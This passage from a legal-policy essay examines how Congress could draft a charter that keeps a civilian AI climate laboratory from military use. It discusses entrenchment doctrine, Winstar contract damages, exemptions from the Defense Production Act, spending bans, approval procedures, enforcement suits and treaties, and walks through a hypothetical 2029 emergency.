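Two federal appeals courts disagreed about this in December 2020, as Notice & Comment recounts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the rider did not qualify without the citation, and noted that courts are especially reluctant to find that a spending rider has silently repealed a permanent law. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that the citation requirement was an unconstitutional attempt to bind later Congresses. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Congress did not have to follow the requirement and that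 the rider still justified secrecy. It stressed that Congress was only renewing an old restriction, so it might have ruled differently on a new rider.

The Second Circuit's ruling should worry the laboratory most. Congress had adopted the citation requirement to stop unnoticed exceptions, but it created one within months, probably because someone reused the previous year's wording.

### Four ways to word the end of a firewall

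Congress could also weaken the charter through the annual defense authorization bill. It passes one nearly every year, and few members would vote against the whole bill because of one paragraph about a climate laboratory.

Suppose section 5 of the charter forbids any federal officer to use the laboratory for a military purpose, and requires any later law that changes section 5 to cite it. The table lists four provisions that a later Congress might pass.

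| Bill | Provision | Likely effect on the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI law | "Federal laboratories shall support national defense where appropriate." | None, because military work is not "appropriate" at a laboratory that may not do it |
| A spending bill | "$60 million is for Air Force computing at civilian laboratories." | Probably none, because the Air Force can spend the money at other laboratories |
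| A spending bill | "$60 million is for the Air Force to train missile-warning models at the Laboratory." | Probably lifted for this project, though the missing citation gives the laboratory an argument |
| The defense authorization bill | "Notwithstanding section 5 of the charter, the Defense Department may use the Laboratory." | Lifted |

The first two provisions leave the firewall in force because courts give effect to both laws if they can, as the Supreme Court did in *Morton v. Mancari*. The third is harder to reconcile with the charter because training a missile-warning model for the Air Force at the laboratory is a military use of the laboratory. A judge who enforced section 5 would leave the appropriation with nothing to pay for.

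The missing citation would then matter. A judge who followed the Ninth Circuit might say that Congress had provided money but not permission. Under *Dorsey*, the judge would instead ask whether Congress had made its intention plain, and naming both the laboratory and the project seems to do that.

A provision in a yearly spending bill normally expires with that year's funding. The firewall would then apply again unless Congress renewed the provision, as it did for years with the gun-data rider. But one year is long enough for four 90-day training runs.

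### Winstar and the price of a broken promise

A contract can make a change of law expensive. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the government's insurance fund lacked the money to close every failing savings bank, so regulators persuaded healthier banks and investors to take some over. In return, the buyers could count part of what they had overpaid as an asset, which helped them meet minimum capital requirements. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this accounting. Banks that had relied on it fell short of the requirements, and regulators seized some of them.

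Three of the companies sued, and the Supreme Court decided their cases together in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). The new law remained in force and barred regulators from honoring the agreements. But the agreements had put the risk of such a change on the government, so the Court held it "liable in damages for breach." The Court left the federal claims court to determine the amounts, and many similar lawsuits followed, according to a 1998 Department of Justice memorandum.

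This fits the rule against entrenchment because the contract did not stop Congress from legislating. It only made the government pay for the consequences.

Suppose the laboratory's partner, a Canadian institute, pays $30 million in advance for ten years of access to its models and chips. Under the agreement, the laboratory will do no military work during that time, and the United States will bear the loss if Congress changes the law. After four years, Congress passes a defense bill that opens the laboratory to the Air Force. The institute's rules forbid it to take part in military projects, so it has to leave.

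The institute could not remove the Air Force, because the new law is valid and no judge would order the department to disobey it. It also could not make the laboratory delete models trained on Canadian data if the new law let the Air Force use them. It could sue for money. If similar computing costs $4 million a year elsewhere, replacing the last six years would cost $24 million. The government might offer $18 million, the unused 60% of the original payment.

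In its defense, the government could also argue that the official who signed had no authority to make such a promise, or that a public law of general application excuses it from performing. The second defense failed in *Winstar*, and it would be weaker still for a statutory paragraph aimed at one laboratory. A more serious danger is a clause, common in federal contracts, that lets the government end the agreement for its own convenience. Such a clause could reduce the claim to little more than the institute's costs.

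The outcome would depend on how the agreement assigns the risk. If the agreement merely described the laboratory as "a civilian facility under its charter", the government would cite the Rock Creek Park case, in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts should strictly interpret grants of private rights against the government. The farmers who use the forecasts would be in the same position as the park's neighbors, because they benefit from the laboratory's civilian status but have no promise that it will last.

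Having to pay $24 million would not deter a Congress that wanted the laboratory for a war. Twenty such contracts would cost $480 million, which might at least lead members to ask whether the Air Force could rent computers elsewhere.

### What keeps a repealable law in place

Most federal statutes survive for political reasons. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call political methods of making a policy last "functional entrenchment," and find it hard to justify restricting formal entrenchment but not these methods. A firewall could use several of them, though a crisis would weaken each one.

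A president who supports the firewall can veto its repeal. In an emergency, however, the president is likely to be the one asking for the laboratory, and once Congress had lifted the firewall, the president could veto a bill to restore it.

Committees and Senate rules also protect existing law. Doran counts many points at which a few people can stop a bill. The chair of a science committee might refuse to take up a repeal, and under the rules he described in 2018, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Southern senators blocked ten civil rights measures between the 1920s and the 1960s by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. But leaders can take a bill straight to the floor, and a defense bill would go through the armed services committees, whose members have less reason to protect a climate laboratory. The 60-vote requirement is also only a Senate rule. Simple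 majorities set it aside for nominations in 2013 and 2017, and they could do the same for a war measure.

People who benefit from a law will often defend it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a theory by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, who attribute the most durable statutes to successful social movements and the agencies that carry out the laws. The laboratory would have farmers, airlines and scientists on its side, but probably no social movement. In a war, Congress could divide these supporters by promising that the forecasts would continue. An airline would also not want to seem to put its flight schedules ahead of soldiers' lives.

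Public attention makes an open repeal politically difficult, so a little-noticed paragraph in a long bill is more dangerous than a bill whose title announces the change. After an attack, Congress might not need to hide the change. The power over wire communications that it gave the president after Pearl Harbor is still in the U.S. Code. A wartime paragraph opening the laboratory to the military could last just as long if Congress gave it no expiry date, because supporters of the civilian laboratory would need a new law to reverse it, at a time when most voters had stopped thinking about the issue.

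## Drafting a charter that is harder to override

Congress can repeal any protection in a charter, and in a war it might do so within days. A drafter has more influence over what a president can do without Congress. The table lists the main protections and the powers each one guards against.

| Device | What it mainly answers | Who can remove it, and how | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception written into an emergency statute | Rated orders, allocation, seizure, sanctions | Congress, by amending that statute | Days in a crisis |
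| Permanent ban on spending for military use | Paid work for the Pentagon, loans of staff | Congress, by lifting the ban or paying for a named project | Days; a paragraph in a spending bill is enough |
| The same ban as a yearly rider | The same | Congress, by leaving it out of the next bill | A year at most, with no vote on the ban itself |
| Notice and a waiting period | Quiet transfers | Congress, by statute | Days |
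| Approval by joint resolution | Loans of machines or models | Congress, by passing the resolution | About two weeks on a fast track, or a day if both houses agree |
| Automatic expiry | Emergency use that never ends | Congress, by extending the date | Days |
| A named party's right to sue | Violations that nobody in government will challenge | Congress, by statute, even during a lawsuit | Days |
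| Fast court review | Delay | Congress, by statute; a higher court can also suspend an order | Hours, for a higher court |

A president can't lawfully remove any of these devices alone, but can ignore them or have government lawyers declare them void.

### Exceptions in the emergency statutes

Congress could best protect the example laboratory from emergency powers by exempting it in the emergency statutes themselves. If the Defense Production Act (DPA) excluded the laboratory, the president would have no power over it under the act, and a court would have no conflict between the act and the charter to resolve.

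IEEPA, the sanctions law, offers a model for the charter's wording. In the U.S. Code, its list of exceptions begins by saying that the president's authority "does not include" the power to regulate certain things, "directly or indirectly". Congress added the exception for publications and other informational materials in 1988. It replaced the wording in 1994 and applied the new version to presidential actions already in effect, according to the legislative notes reproduced by Justia. The exception helped block the TikTok ban in 2020, so such wording can stop a president in court, though Congress needed two attempts to get it right.

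A similar exception in Title I of the DPA could read:

> "This title grants no authority to require, directly or indirectly, any use of the Laboratory's computers, models or data. A supplier filling an order under this title may not cut its deliveries to the Laboratory by a larger share than its deliveries to other civilian customers."

The first sentence avoids the words "military" and "national defense" because officials could disagree about what they cover. The exception would also prevent the president from using the DPA to make the laboratory work on hurricane response, but the department could ask the laboratory to do that work because it is civilian.

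The second sentence protects the rented chips. The military can still buy computing power, but the supplier may not make the laboratory bear more than its share of the shortage. Section 707 of the DPA might still shield a supplier that broke this rule from damages, so the contractor would need to ask for an injunction.

Congress would have to add similar exceptions to the other production and seizure statutes. If it left out section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the government could place its order under that law instead. A convenient time to add the exceptions would be the next renewal of the DPA, now pending as the U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). The government could then no longer rely on Congress having renewed the DPA after passing the charter.

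### A ban on military money

The Constitution forbids the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Even Eddington, who doubts that ordinary statutes can restrain future presidents, accepts that a specific spending rider can sometimes work.

The best evidence that a funding ban can constrain a president who opposes it comes from the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Since 2011 Congress has barred the use of federal money to move the prison's detainees to the United States. President Obama wanted to close the prison and objected to the ban when he signed it, but he obeyed it for the rest of his presidency.

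A smaller case from the same year had the opposite outcome. Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China, and the office's director met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department defended the meetings as diplomacy, which it said Congress could not restrict. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law, but nobody faced charges.

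Spending bans have an advantage over a general ban on military use because they affect officials far below the president. Knowingly spending money that Congress has not provided is a crime, though prosecutors have almost never brought charges. Personal liability is a more practical deterrent. Officials who certify federal payments may have to repay illegal ones themselves, so they have good reason to ask for a payment's legal basis in writing.

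Congress already uses this device against the Pentagon. A stopgap spending law signed in September 2026 bars the Pentagon from starting new production, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) restricts any "authority granted" as well as money, and the previous year's stopgap, available on GovInfo, uses the same wording. The restriction ends with the stopgap, on December 11 at the latest, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. A charter should therefore make its ban permanent instead of relying on Congress to repeat it.

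The ban should also cover money that a president moves during an emergency. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump less than he wanted for a border wall, so he declared an emergency and used military construction funds. A 2025 bill reproduced by Congress.wiki would stop presidents from using emergency powers to fund a project after Congress has withheld the money.

For the laboratory, the ban could read:

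> "No federal officer may use money or authority from any source, including an emergency power, to pay for work at the Laboratory for the Defense Department, an intelligence agency or the nuclear weapons program, or to give any of them the Laboratory's models, data or unpublished results."

The list includes the nuclear weapons program because it belongs to the Energy Department, and a ban on Pentagon money alone would miss it. Naming customers instead of purposes leaves less room for narrow interpretation. The Air Force could not start with a small purchase of fog forecasts and gradually expand it. The ban would also make some harmless work illegal, though pilots could still read whatever the laboratory published.

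### Notice, approval and expiry after *Chadha*

The Congressional Research Service notes that when the Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *Chadha*, it also approved of laws that make an agency report its plans and then wait. The charter could require the department to notify Congress 30 days before a proposed transfer, with nothing leaving the laboratory until the 30 days have passed.

An impatient president might ignore such rules. In 2014, the law required 30 days' notice to Congress before the Pentagon moved anyone out of Guantánamo. The Obama administration exchanged five Taliban detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, and told Congress on the day of the exchange. Auditors found that the Pentagon had broken the law, but the detainees were already in Qatar, and model weights would be just as hard to get back after a transfer.

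Even if the president waited, Congress would usually need a veto-proof majority to stop the transfer. Requiring a joint resolution of approval instead blocks the transfer unless Congress passes one.

The Congressional Research Service warns that approval rules may face a constitutional challenge if Congress gives the executive a power and then lets one house block its use by withholding consent. Courts have not decided this question. The charter can avoid most of this problem by giving the president no power to transfer anything. The department could then only propose a transfer, which Congress could ignore.

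An approval clause usually makes it easier for Congress to open the laboratory, because it adds a fast track that limits debate and bypasses the filibuster. Congress could open the laboratory without the clause, since a joint resolution is a law like any other that Congress might pass. A drafter who wants the strongest possible ban should leave the clause out.

A charter that does include a lending power with conditions should provide that the power ends if a court strikes down any of them. Congress did this in 1986 when it handed Washington's two airports to a new authority and gave a board of its own members a veto over major decisions. Under the law, the authority could no longer make those decisions if a court disabled the board. The Supreme Court rejected the board in 1991, and Congress had to rewrite the arrangement.

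Automatic expiry should also cover what the military made during the loan. The Article One Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress that would make emergencies depend on congressional approval, would end contracts signed under an emergency power when the emergency ended. The charter would need to go further and require the military to delete its copies of any models, although nobody outside the military could easily check that it had done so.

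### A party that can sue

Someone outside the executive branch must be able to enforce these clauses. IEEPA lets a judge examine classified evidence in private but creates no right to judicial review, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1702*. A charter should create that right and also let the judge examine classified evidence in private.

The charter should also require disputed work to stop as soon as someone sues. Similarly, under federal contracting law, when a losing bidder protests a contract, the agency generally has to pause it while the Comptroller General, an officer of Congress, reviews the protest for up to 100 days. Officials can go ahead sooner in compelling circumstances. Two appeals courts upheld this system in the 1980s, partly because of that exception.

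In 1994 another appeals court rejected a delay that the airport board's successor could impose at its own discretion. The Congressional Research Service explains that an outside party starts the pause in a contract protest, whereas the airport board could start the delay itself. It would therefore be safer to let a private lawsuit, rather than Congress, trigger the laboratory's pause. The Supreme Court accepted another automatic pause in *Miller v. French* (2000), a case about court orders on prison conditions.

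An enforcement clause could read:

> "State University has the right to a tenth of the Laboratory's computing time and to immediate notice of any military request, and may sue to enforce this charter. Filing a suit stops the disputed work for 60 days or until the court rules, whichever comes first. The judge may examine classified evidence in private."

The computing time and the notice give the university something concrete to lose, which it needs for standing to sue. An American university is a better choice than the laboratory's Canadian partner, because few members of Congress would want to let a foreign institute stop defense work during a war.

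Pausing the work until the court rules is more useful than setting a deadline for the judges, because a pause gives the government its own reasons to want a quick ruling. Congress put challenges to its 2002 campaign finance law on a fast track, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and the final decision still took about 20 months.

### One week in March 2029

Suppose the laboratory has a 2027 charter and Congress has kept renewing the DPA. The table compares the simple charter, which only forbids federal officers from using the laboratory for a military purpose, with one that adds the three sample clauses.

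| Date | Event | Simple charter | With the three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 5, 2029 | The president declares a national emergency after attacks on American satellites | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Tuesday, March 6 | The Pentagon places a rated order for 40,000 of the cloud supplier's 100,000 chips | The supplier cuts the laboratory from 12,000 rented chips to 4,000 | The laboratory keeps 7,200 rented chips |
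| Thursday, March 8 | The department classifies the model that predicts fog over airfields | 210 of 240 scientists lose access, and the Air Force gets the forecasts | The same 210 lose access, but the department may not give the Air Force the forecasts |
| Friday, March 9 | Under pressure, the contractor appoints a new director, who offers the Air Force the laboratory's own 4,000 chips | The work starts on Monday | The work has no lawful funding, and the university can stop it by suing on Monday |

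With the exception, the laboratory's training run takes about 129 days under the rated order instead of 180, but the laboratory still loses 4,800 chips because the order is lawful.

The stronger charter protects least against the classification order. The spending ban keeps the forecasts from the Air Force but does not restore access for farmers, airlines or most of the laboratory's own scientists. The university could ask a judge to review the decision in private, but judges rarely overrule the executive on secrecy. Congress could add a rule that the laboratory's results become public after 90 days unless a court extends the secrecy. The president's lawyers would argue that this rule is unconstitutional, and they might win for results that clearly revealed military secrets.

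No clause keeps the old director in place. In July 2026, after the Supreme Court had weakened protections against dismissal, the lawyer Mark Herrmann suggested in Above the Law that Congress use its control of spending instead. For example, an agency could automatically lose a tenth of its funding for each person the president tried to fire without good cause. He admitted that one version would let a president close an agency by firing a few people. Cutting the laboratory's funding would be a poor choice, because a president who wanted its chips might not mind ending its climate research. Congress could instead penalize the Air Force by barring any military request for 180 days after a change of director.

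Suppose the Office of Legal Counsel declares all three clauses void on Saturday. Under the simple charter, the president might need only the new director's cooperation. Under the stronger one, the president also needs an official willing to certify the payments and a contractor willing to defy the pause. The university can go to court before the Air Force has trained anything.

The director could still copy the laboratory's existing models onto a drive on Friday night, before a legal pause begins on Monday. To prevent this, the charter could require two people from different organizations to approve any export of the model weights, and the laboratory could build that requirement into its computers.

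### Nonprofits, states and universities

Congress could also put the program outside the executive branch, in a nonprofit corporation that owned the machines and model weights. The corporation would need the same exception from the DPA as the laboratory.

How hard a charter is to override depends largely on who appoints the board, so the charter should let universities or scientific societies choose most of the directors. Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit, but let the president appoint most of its directors. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of them and took over the building. A judge ruled in May that the takeover was illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in June. The Supreme Court had already held in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) that Amtrak was part of the government for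 free-speech purposes, partly because the government permanently controlled a majority of its board.

A nonprofit can also run out of money. In 2025 Congress canceled about $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit it had created to support public radio and television, and the corporation voted to dissolve in January 2026. An endowment would make an AI program much harder to shut down by cutting its funding, but it would have to be large enough to pay for new chips every few years.

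The directors might abandon the mission themselves. OpenAI, whose parent was a nonprofit, removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. A statute can forbid such a change. State attorneys general also supervise charities, so a program organized as a charity would have an enforcer the president can't dismiss.

A contract with a state or its university would give the program a different owner. A state's promise to keep the machines civilian is in one respect firmer than a federal one, because the constitutional ban on impairing contracts binds only states. Courts still allow some reasonable changes, particularly in emergencies. The state also would not be immune from federal orders. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not command state officials to run a federal program, but courts usually uphold laws that treat states and companies alike,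 and the DPA covers both.

Universities also depend on federal money, so the one named in the sample clause would face pressure over its funding if it sued. In April 2025 the government froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university refused a list of demands. A judge ruled the freeze illegal that September, but a less wealthy university might have given in within weeks.

### Treaties and shared custody

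A treaty could commit the United States to keep the laboratory civilian. It would take longer than passing a statute, since two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, and it would be no harder for Congress to override in domestic law. Treaties and federal statutes have the same rank in American law, so the later one prevails, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). A treaty may also have no direct effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out, as the Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

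A statute that overrode the treaty would leave the United States in breach of its promise to the other countries. They could complain, stop sharing data or withdraw their scientists. The breach would matter, but an American judge would not order the Air Force out of the building because of it.

Presidents can also leave treaties. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left the following June without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect the laboratory's treaty with a similar law, but no court has ruled on such a law.

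Shared custody would put some of the assets beyond one government's reach. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a possible model. Its founding convention states that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to make its results public. Its member states govern it together, so no single member can redirect it by changing a national law.

The location of the machines would matter as much as the treaty. If the data center stayed in Virginia, American officials could still enter it. If it moved to Canada, the Canadian government would have its own emergency powers, and sending the weights there might require an American export license. The partners could encrypt the stored weights so that decrypting them required a key from each country. This would protect the weights in storage, but whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them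 while the model was running.

### Whether an override should exist

Some people would object to any charter that makes the laboratory hard to use in a war. Elected leaders are responsible for the country's survival, and voters can punish them for failing. The laboratory's scientists and the university with the right to sue answer to far fewer people. If the laboratory had the only model that could warn of a missile attack, a law reserving it for weather forecasts would be hard to justify to the victims. President Lincoln made a related argument in 1861, after suspending habeas corpus without Congress, when he asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted to keep that one intact.

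The opposing argument is that a promise with a known exception for war fails in the situation it was meant for. The Canadian institute wants to know whether its data will end up in a weapon, which is most likely during a war. A rival government would also have to treat the laboratory as reserve military computing capacity, whatever its researchers did in peacetime. An easy override also gives officials a reason to declare an emergency.

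The disagreement depends partly on whether the military could get the same resources elsewhere. The laboratory owns 4,000 chips, while its cloud supplier alone has 100,000, so the Pentagon gives up little computing power by leaving the laboratory alone. The case for overriding the charter is much stronger for a uniquely capable model, because it is harder to replace, but partners would also most want to keep such a model out of military hands.

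A narrow, public and temporary override could partly address both concerns. Congress would have to approve each use in advance by a joint resolution that named the task, the number of chips and the end date. The department would publish the terms, and the loan would end after 90 days unless Congress voted again. The military would get computing time but no copies of the laboratory's models.

The Article One Act has some useful procedures for drafting such a charter. Democrat Cohen and Republican Roy reintroduced it in August, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) described an earlier Senate version with the same 30-day limit on emergencies that Congress has not approved. Committees would have 10 days to report an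 approval resolution before losing control of it, and debate would be limited in both houses. If Congress refused to approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of the term.

The laboratory's charter has to require approval before emergency powers are used, because officials could copy every model in the building on the first day. It should not follow the bill's timing. The U.S. Congress text lets a president use emergency powers for 30 days before Congress has to approve them. The 2025 bill on GovInfo is looser because it allows 20 days on which each house is in session, which could take months.

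People who want a broader override would reply that an attack may not leave two weeks for a vote. That is a good objection when an existing model could help within minutes, but a much weaker one for training a new model, since a 90-day run can usually wait for Congress.

People who want no override would still see this one as weakening the promise, and the fast track does make military use somewhat easier to approve. But Congress could open the laboratory by statute anyway, so a charter can't guarantee that this will never happen, though it can guarantee partners a warning. If the charter let the Canadian institute withdraw its data before any loan began, the institute would know in advance what it could lose in an override and could decide whether to join on those terms.
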